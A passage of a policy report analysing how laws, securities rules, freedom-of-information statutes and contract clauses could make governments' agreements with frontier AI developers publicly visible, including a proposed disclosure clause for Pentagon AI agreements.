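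Under section 5(e), SB 53 gives way to federal law that preempts it, but an executive order that tells officials to bring lawsuits doesn't have that effect. California's duties apply in full for now, though Congress could override them. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft that would have done so for three years, but the draft's sponsors now propose to keep stronger state rules.

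### Disclosure to investors

A developer that sells shares to the public also has to report to investors. In the United States, its prospectus must describe the main risks to the business, and it must file its most important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them. The developer may black out terms that it keeps private and that are not material to investors.

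Anthropic filed a prospectus before its stock-market launch in November 2026. In it, the company warned that the government's actions and attitudes towards it could reduce revenue, disrupt the business and damage its reputation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights the Pentagon among the risk factors. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a further warning that the company's position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action".

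Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that companies, particularly government contractors, routinely give such warnings. Companies use them to tell investors that a relationship with the government could go wrong, not to explain what they do for the government.

Securities law reveals little about individual AI contracts because it requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its share sale. For a company that raised that much, an agreement worth at most $200 million is unlikely to be material, whatever it allows the military to do. Losing all federal business over a dispute might be material. Accounting rules also require a company to disclose when one customer provides at least 10 per cent of its revenue, and they treat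 the whole federal government as a single customer.

SEC rules forbid companies to include classified information in their filings. A listed company normally has four business days to report a cyberattack once it decides that the attack is material, but the US attorney general can delay the report if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. Private companies such as OpenAI don't have to file any of these documents.

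The SEC's questions may be more informative. Its staff comment on a draft prospectus, the company replies, and the SEC usually publishes the letters, no sooner than 20 business days after it finishes its review. If the staff asked Anthropic to explain its government contracts, the exchange should become public without anyone requesting it, although the company can ask the SEC to keep parts confidential.

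### A model built only for a classified network

Suppose a large Californian developer sells a model worldwide, then fine-tunes a variant on classified data for use only on a US military network. The table shows which rules would still require a public document.

| Rules | About the classified variant | About the original model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Perhaps a redacted transparency report, unless the contract forbids it | Safety framework and transparency report |
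| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Perhaps a redacted transparency report, if the variant has a link to New York | Safety framework and transparency report |
| EU AI Act | None: the developer does not sell it in the EU | Summary of training content |
| US securities law | None, unless the contract is material to investors | None specifically, but the company must describe its main risks |

The fine-tuned variant is still a frontier model under California's SB 53, which adds the computing power used for fine-tuning to that used for the original training. Supplying it to the Pentagon counts as deployment unless the developer can call it a prototype. The developer must then decide whether it has "substantially modified" the original model. SB 53 lets developers set their own test for this, which they must describe in their safety frameworks, so a company could decide that fine-tuning for one customer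 does not qualify.

If the variant qualifies, the developer must publish a transparency report by the day it hands the model over. The intended uses and the risk assessments would probably be classified, so the report might be a nearly blank page with a note explaining the gaps. The public would still learn from it that the variant exists. If the contract forbids the developer to disclose the variant's existence, section 5(d) removes the duty to publish the report.

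If Air Force staff used the variant at their research laboratory in Rome, New York, the contract alone would not excuse the developer from publishing the redacted page. The developer would have to show that federal law prevented publication, and could argue that the variant's existence was itself classified. If it stayed silent, the state's attorney general would have little chance of finding out.

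Incidents involving the variant would also be hard to report. The state offices that receive incident reports may have no staff with the necessary security clearance, and a developer can't lawfully send them classified details. They might get only an unclassified outline, or nothing, while the Pentagon gets the full account.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who work on the risk of critical incidents. If they reasonably believe that a developer's activities pose a catastrophic danger, the developer may not stop them from telling a federal authority or punish them for doing so. An engineer worried about the variant could therefore go to a federal inspector general with the right clearance, although the public would probably not learn of the complaint.

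## Writing disclosure into contracts, charters and statutes

Courts disagree about contractors' files largely because nobody decided at the start of the work who could see them. A government can decide this in advance through a contract, the terms of a grant, the law that sets up a company, or an order that names a company. Governments have tried all four, with uneven results.

### The Energy Department's clause on records

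Private contractors run 16 of the US Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. A standard clause in their contracts, *Access to and Ownership of Records* (2024), gives the government ownership of every record they acquire or generate in doing the work, apart from some listed categories. A Department of Energy regulation (2022) commits the department to releasing government-owned records even when only the contractor has them, unless a US FOIA exemption applies. However, if the contractor certifies that disclosing commercially valuable technical data would harm its competitive position, the department releases the data only if it has its own copy.

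Contract terms can help make a contractor's records subject to freedom-of-information law. *Freedom of Information Act (In)Applicability to Government Contractors* (Sekera and Agostino, 2017) lists a 1998 case in which a federal court in New Mexico held that a contractor's records were agency records because the contract and the regulation showed that the department meant to control them. The Tenth Circuit, which covers New Mexico, has since refused to treat contractual ownership as enough, so the regulation may now matter more than the contract clause.

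The listed categories of records that stay with the contractor include personnel files, legal advice, procurement records and licences for technology developed at the laboratory. In August 2025 John Vistica asked the Department of Energy for the design documents that competing teams had written for a nuclear reactor NASA wants to put on the Moon. He wanted only the title pages, headers, footers and file data, and said the department could black out the rest. The contractor that runs Idaho National Laboratory had collected the documents through its own request for proposals. *In the Matter of John Vistica* (2026), a decision by the department's appeals office, held that they were procurement records and so belonged to the contractor. The department could inspect and copy them, but the office ruled that this "falls far short" of control. Vistica argued that NASA had paid for the studies, but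 the office had no power to decide for another agency.

The law firm DLA Piper asked for records of a licence that Battelle, which runs Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, had granted to a battery company. The firm won its first appeal to the Department of Energy, *In the Matter of DLA Piper LLP* (2021), because officials had relied on the ownership clause without applying the courts' tests. It lost the second, *In the Matter of DLA Piper, LLP* (2022). Battelle's emails were on the department's servers, so two of the four control factors favoured the firm, but the contract's wording decided the appeal against it. In August 2022, NPR reported that the battery technology, developed with public money, had ended up with a Chinese manufacturer. An AI developer negotiating a similar clause would probably concentrate on the exceptions, since they kept both sets of documents secret.

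The Energy Department's clause already applies to some use of frontier models. When staff at Lawrence Livermore type prompts into Claude, the laboratory's contractor is generating records in the course of its work, and those records belong to the government by default. But under the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Regulation* (2014), a laboratory has to pass the clause on to subcontractors only for hazardous work, such as jobs involving radiation or asbestos. If Anthropic keeps the only copy of a log, the clause might not require the company to produce it.

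### The Shelby Amendment

In 1998 Congress partly reversed the *Forsham* rule that a grant recipient's data are not agency records. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Access to Data from Federally Funded Research*, the change came from a dispute over Harvard's "Six Cities" study, which linked air pollution to ill health. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on the study for stricter air-quality standards. Industry groups asked for the data, and the researchers refused because they had promised participants confidentiality. Senator Richard Shelby's amendment to a spending bill then required the White House budget office to make "all data produced under an award" available through US FOIA.

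After two drafts and more than 12,000 public comments, the budget office narrowed the rule to data behind published findings that an agency has officially cited in support of an action with the force of law. It also excluded trade secrets, commercial information, drafts and plans for future research. Shelby called the result "still narrow in scope" but a good first step.

Few people have used the rule. In its first three years, only the EPA and the National Institutes of Health received requests under it. None of the 42 requests qualified, and 11 concerned projects funded before the rule took effect. A later study found only two requests to the EPA between 2002 and 2012, one about the chemical perchlorate and one about lead, and the agency granted both.

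The current wording, in Authors Alliance's *Legal Pathways to Open Access* (2024), keeps these limits. A requester could use the exception to obtain files from the Allen Institute for AI's federally funded project to build open models only if the institute had published a finding and an agency had cited it in, say, a regulation on AI. The exception also does not apply to ordinary procurement contracts.

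Scientists objected to the amendment, fearing for their independence. *Letter by National Academy of Sciences President Bruce Alberts* supported sharing data but warned that using US FOIA to do it would probably encourage litigation. A case under Georgia's records law illustrates the scientists' concern. The tobacco company R.J. Reynolds sought the records of a researcher who had found that young children recognised its cartoon camel, and wanted to interview the children. The researcher resigned and gave up that line of work. The Shelby rule has caused little trouble of this kind, but too few requests have qualified to show how a broader rule would work. Its answer to the objection about cost is more useful, because an agency that obtains data solely to answer a request may charge the requester for both its own and the researcher's expenses.

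### Laws and orders that name a company

Congress can apply US FOIA to a body that isn't an agency, as it did with Amtrak. The Department of Justice's guide to FOIA lists two other examples, the United States Institute of Peace and the Neighborhood Reinvestment Corporation. A company covered this way can also use FOIA's exemptions. In 2004 a federal appeals court let Amtrak withhold its inspector general's audit papers as internal deliberations. If Congress created a national AI company or a fund to hold shares in OpenAI, one sentence in the founding law applying FOIA to it would avoid years of argument about whether the government controlled it.

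British ministers can extend UK FOIA without a new Act. Under section 5, they can designate a body that appears to exercise public functions, or a contractor that provides a service which is a function of the authority paying for it. They have used the public-functions power for the Association of Chief Police Officers, the Financial Ombudsman Service and the university admissions service in 2011, and for Network Rail in 2015. When the Information Commissioner called for wider coverage in 2019, no minister had used the contractor power.

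That power would fit only some AI work. A company that tested models for the AI Security Institute under contract would be a plausible candidate, because testing is the institute's job, but one that sold chatbots to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would not. The government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are not contracts.

Scottish ministers have a similar power under Scotland's own FOI law and have used it more. A 2013 order covered trusts that councils had set up to run leisure and cultural services. A 2016 order covered the companies running Scotland's two private prisons, along with some schools and secure accommodation for children, and a 2019 order covered housing associations and other registered social landlords. Each order lists the functions it covers, so a landlord has to answer requests about its housing services but not about everything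 it does.

Neither company gave up its contract. Serco ran Kilmarnock prison until its 25-year contract expired in 2024, and Sodexo still runs the other prison, Addiewell. This is only modest evidence about AI, because prison operators have only governments as customers, while a frontier developer has millions of customers. Ministers would find it harder to impose a duty on a company that could easily do without the contract.

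In the United States, members of Congress have introduced the Private Prison Information Act many times since 2005, but no version has become law. The bill would extend similar coverage to private prisons by treating their records about federal prisoners as if a federal agency held them. Corrections Corporation of America, now CoreCivic, lobbied on it. Scottish ministers needed only parliamentary approval of an order under an existing law, whereas the American sponsors needed both houses of Congress to pass a new one against organised opposition. A general power to designate contractors is therefore probably more useful than a bill about a single industry.

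### What US contracts for AI require now

Federal agencies already have suitable wording for contractors' records in the National Archives' *Records Management Language for Contracts*. Under this model clause, the agency owns all data and records produced under the contract. Contractors may not destroy them without authority and must pass the same duties on to subcontractors. Data made for the government's use are subject to US FOIA once the contractor delivers them or they fall under the government's legal control. The Archives recommends including such terms in most contracts, but each agency decides whether to add them. In the Pentagon's other transaction agreements with AI developers, the two sides negotiate nearly all the terms.

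The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for the whole government, has proposed contract terms for AI. Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) explains that suppliers would have to keep government data separate from other customers' data. Only the government could use models customised for it. When the contract ended, the supplier would have to delete all government data, including backups, and certify that it had done so.

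The deletion rule would protect privacy and security, but it could also destroy the only copy of officials' conversations with a chatbot. If "government data" includes prompts and replies, the agency would need to export them before the supplier deleted them. The Archives' wording would help because it forbids destruction except under the agency's approved schedules.

Other guidance mostly protects the government's own interests. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office tells civilian agencies to settle who owns data and to avoid depending on one supplier. A December 2025 memorandum tells agencies to obtain usage policies and model documentation from suppliers of large language models, which lets people request those documents under freedom-of-information law. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the Defense Department's August 2025 guide to acquiring rights in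 AI systems. The department wants to be able to maintain and upgrade the systems without the original supplier, because the armed forces had trouble repairing aircraft when they lacked the technical data. These rights could also bring more of a developer's documents into the department's files.

Trope also describes the performance reports that federal officials write on contractors at least once a year. The government treats these reports as part of choosing future suppliers and doesn't release them under US FOIA. The Pentagon could therefore have a detailed record of how well a model had worked without the public seeing any of it.

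### A clause for AI agreements

These precedents suggest what an agency could put in an agreement with a developer. One version might read as follows:

1. This clause covers everything the developer creates or receives in carrying out the agreement. That includes officials' prompts and the model's replies, usage figures, tests done for the department, notes on incidents affecting its version of the model, and correspondence about limits on use. It excludes model weights, source code, training data and the developer's general research.
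2. These records belong to the department. The developer stores them for the department for the purposes of records management and may keep a copy.
3. The developer delivers test results and incident reports once they are final, and exports the logs every month. It deletes nothing until the department confirms that it has a copy.
4. When the department receives a request, the developer searches for any covered records it still holds and hands them over within ten working days. The department pays for searches that take longer than an agreed number of hours.
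5. The developer puts the same duties into every subcontract that involves covered records, and is responsible if a subcontractor breaks them.
6. The department publishes the limits on use and the oversight terms within 30 days of signing or changing them, and a summary of each evaluation within 60 days. The developer agrees that this material is not confidential.
7. A named official may delay or black out a passage to protect security. The official gives a written reason each time and reviews the decision after a year.
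8. Delivery is a condition of payment. The department's inspector general may audit compliance, and the department publishes any waiver of this clause.

The exclusions in the first part address the objection about research autonomy. A developer could study its models, discard ideas and argue internally without preparing for requests. But the clause wouldn't cover the safety tests the developer ran before the agreement, which may be what the public most wants to see. The department could get those only by making them a deliverable.

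Ownership is the weakest part on its own. In the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac case, the D.C. Circuit found ownership insufficient, although a federal court once treated an army plant's telephone directory as an agency record when the contractor's copy carried the words "property of the U.S." The records-management wording is meant to bring chat logs within the 2007 amendment on contractors who store an agency's files.

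Delivery would do far more, because courts readily accept that an agency controls documents it has received and uses. It would also make the department responsible for storing a huge number of conversations, some containing personal information. An agency could keep routine logs briefly and senior officials' logs for longer, provided it made those choices publicly.

The search duty is like Australia's rule for companies that serve the public on an agency's behalf. Its cost would fall mainly on small suppliers, so an agency could apply the whole clause only to agreements above, say, $10 million. That would cover the four Pentagon awards of July 2025 and leave out most start-ups. The requirement to bind subcontractors is meant to prevent a result like the one in the Coventry parking case.

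Publication by default would also weaken the exemption for business secrets, because neither side could easily claim that the limits on use are confidential after agreeing from the start that they are not. Publication need not be a heavy burden for developers, since most already publish usage policies for their ordinary customers. OpenAI has publicly described the limits in its Pentagon agreement.

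Some suppliers might still refuse to sign. The Pentagon's awards are small compared with what Anthropic raised in its share sale, so the money may not persuade them. Drafters could first drop the requirement to disclose engineers' incident notes, as long as they kept the one for incident reports. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what the military could do with Claude, which suggests that some developers care more about limits on use than about secrecy.

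The most serious objection to publishing evaluations is that they can teach attackers how to defeat a model's safeguards. A summary can avoid this by leaving out the prompts that worked and giving only the subject of each test, the overall result and whether the developer has fixed the problem. Software companies commonly wait to publish the details of a security flaw until they have fixed it, and the official in part 7 could do the same. Some results would have to stay secret for longer, because the same weakness may remain in later models.

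Conditions on payment are necessary because suppliers don't always cooperate when they have little to lose. Toh and Ayoub report that a Pentagon unit asked AI suppliers to fill in worksheets on responsible use. In 2022, the unit's own review found that contractors tended to omit sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The unit lacked the staff and tools to check the answers.

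### The clause applied to a military prototype

Suppose the Pentagon had included this clause in a prototype agreement like those of July 2025. The developer fine-tunes a model on military data and stores the logs on its own servers. The table compares what a requester could expect with and without the clause, assuming nothing is classified.

| Material | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
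| Limits on use and oversight terms | Available on request, perhaps heavily redacted | Published within 30 days |
| Officials' prompts and the replies | May not be agency records | Agency records, though exemptions may cover many of them |
| Tests of the fine-tuned model | Agency records if the developer delivers them, but probably exempt | A public summary, with most details still exempt |
| Engineers' notes on an incident | Probably the developer's own | Government property, though the department may have to fetch them |
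| Safety tests from before the agreement | The developer's own | The developer's own |

The clause would have helped with the "System Oversight" section that the Pentagon blacked out of OpenAI's amendment, but it might not have settled the dispute over "minimal refusal rates". That phrase appeared in a list of deliverables, and the Pentagon could argue that a requirement for how a model behaves is neither a limit on use nor an oversight term. Part 6 should therefore also cover any requirement about what the model must refuse or allow. With that change, the public could have checked whether the phrase was in the signed contract without relying on either side's account.

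A second problem is that OpenAI's amendment concerns classified networks, and the official in part 7 would work for the department that wanted the text kept secret. An outsider would be a better judge. The clause could send disputes about use limits to the US interagency panel that already hears some classification appeals, though the panel would have to take on the work and could be slow.

Officials who prefer secrecy can also leave the clause out, and a later administration can remove it by amendment. Publishing each waiver makes removal visible but doesn't prevent it. Congress could require the clause in all large AI agreements, including other transaction agreements, which would make it more like Scotland's orders.

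### Detail for officials and summaries for the public

Stix and colleagues would divide the information differently. For advanced systems that a company uses internally, they want government agencies to receive evaluation results, rules on who may use the system, and emergency plans. They see good reasons to give the public "minimal or only high-level information", partly to avoid fuelling a race between developers. The public might learn which safety commitments apply and whether an oversight board exists.

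Stix and colleagues' argument is persuasive for capabilities. A detailed account of what an unreleased model can do might push rivals to hurry, and a summary would reduce that risk. The argument is much weaker for the terms of a government's own use, since competitors would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model from a ban on choosing targets without human approval. Stix and colleagues also treat the government mainly as a safeguard against the company. When the government is the customer, it may share the company's wish for secrecy, and somebody outside the deal needs enough detail to notice if it does.

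Auditors, inspectors general and legislators could be those outsiders, and they can see documents that no requester will. Prototype agreements worth more than $5 million must normally give the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, access to the company's records. Exceptions include one for some companies that have not recently accepted government audits. Inspectors general work inside departments and can subpoena contractors' documents.

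Such oversight exposed problems with the Army's augmented-reality headsets, which Microsoft developed under an agreement worth up to $22 billion. As Toh and Ayoub recount, the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2022 that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept the headset. The next year, a congressman disclosed that most soldiers who tried it had reported at least one physical impairment. By then the Army had spent about $1.5 billion. Journalists could not easily have obtained the evidence behind these findings, but the overseers chose the subject and the timing.

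Oversight bodies also depend on the government they oversee. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and Defense Secretary Hegseth later halved the staff of the office that oversees weapons testing. Congress closed its own technology assessment office in the 1990s, so legislators often rely on industry for technical advice. The GAO has complained that when the Pentagon awards agreements to groups of companies, Congress and taxpayers can't easily see which groups receive the money. Requests under US FOIA are slower and yield less detail than official oversight, but anyone can make them. FOIA also complements oversight, because an inspector general's report is an agency record that people can request.

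Three proposals in Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. Because the Commerce Department is an agency, its staff's written findings would be agency records, and the public could request them unless the final law kept them secret. The usual exemptions would still apply.

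How much the public learned would also depend on how each regulator worked. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. US FOIA requires agencies to publish final orders in individual cases without waiting for a request, and a licensing decision usually counts as such an order. An approval or refusal might therefore become public automatically, with commercial details removed.

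Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have less reason to formally find that a model had passed or failed. A requester might then have to infer the regulator's view from evaluation reports and letters.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would probably see more than anyone else. If they read files on the company's computers and took no copies, *Forsham* and the later contractor cases would make those files hard for the public to obtain. The bill's drafters could prevent this by requiring evaluators to write up each inspection and keep the documents they relied on, and by requiring a public summary after a fixed period. But if they exempted the evaluators' reports from US FOIA, as California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's records law,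 the public would have to rely on whatever the regulator chose to publish.
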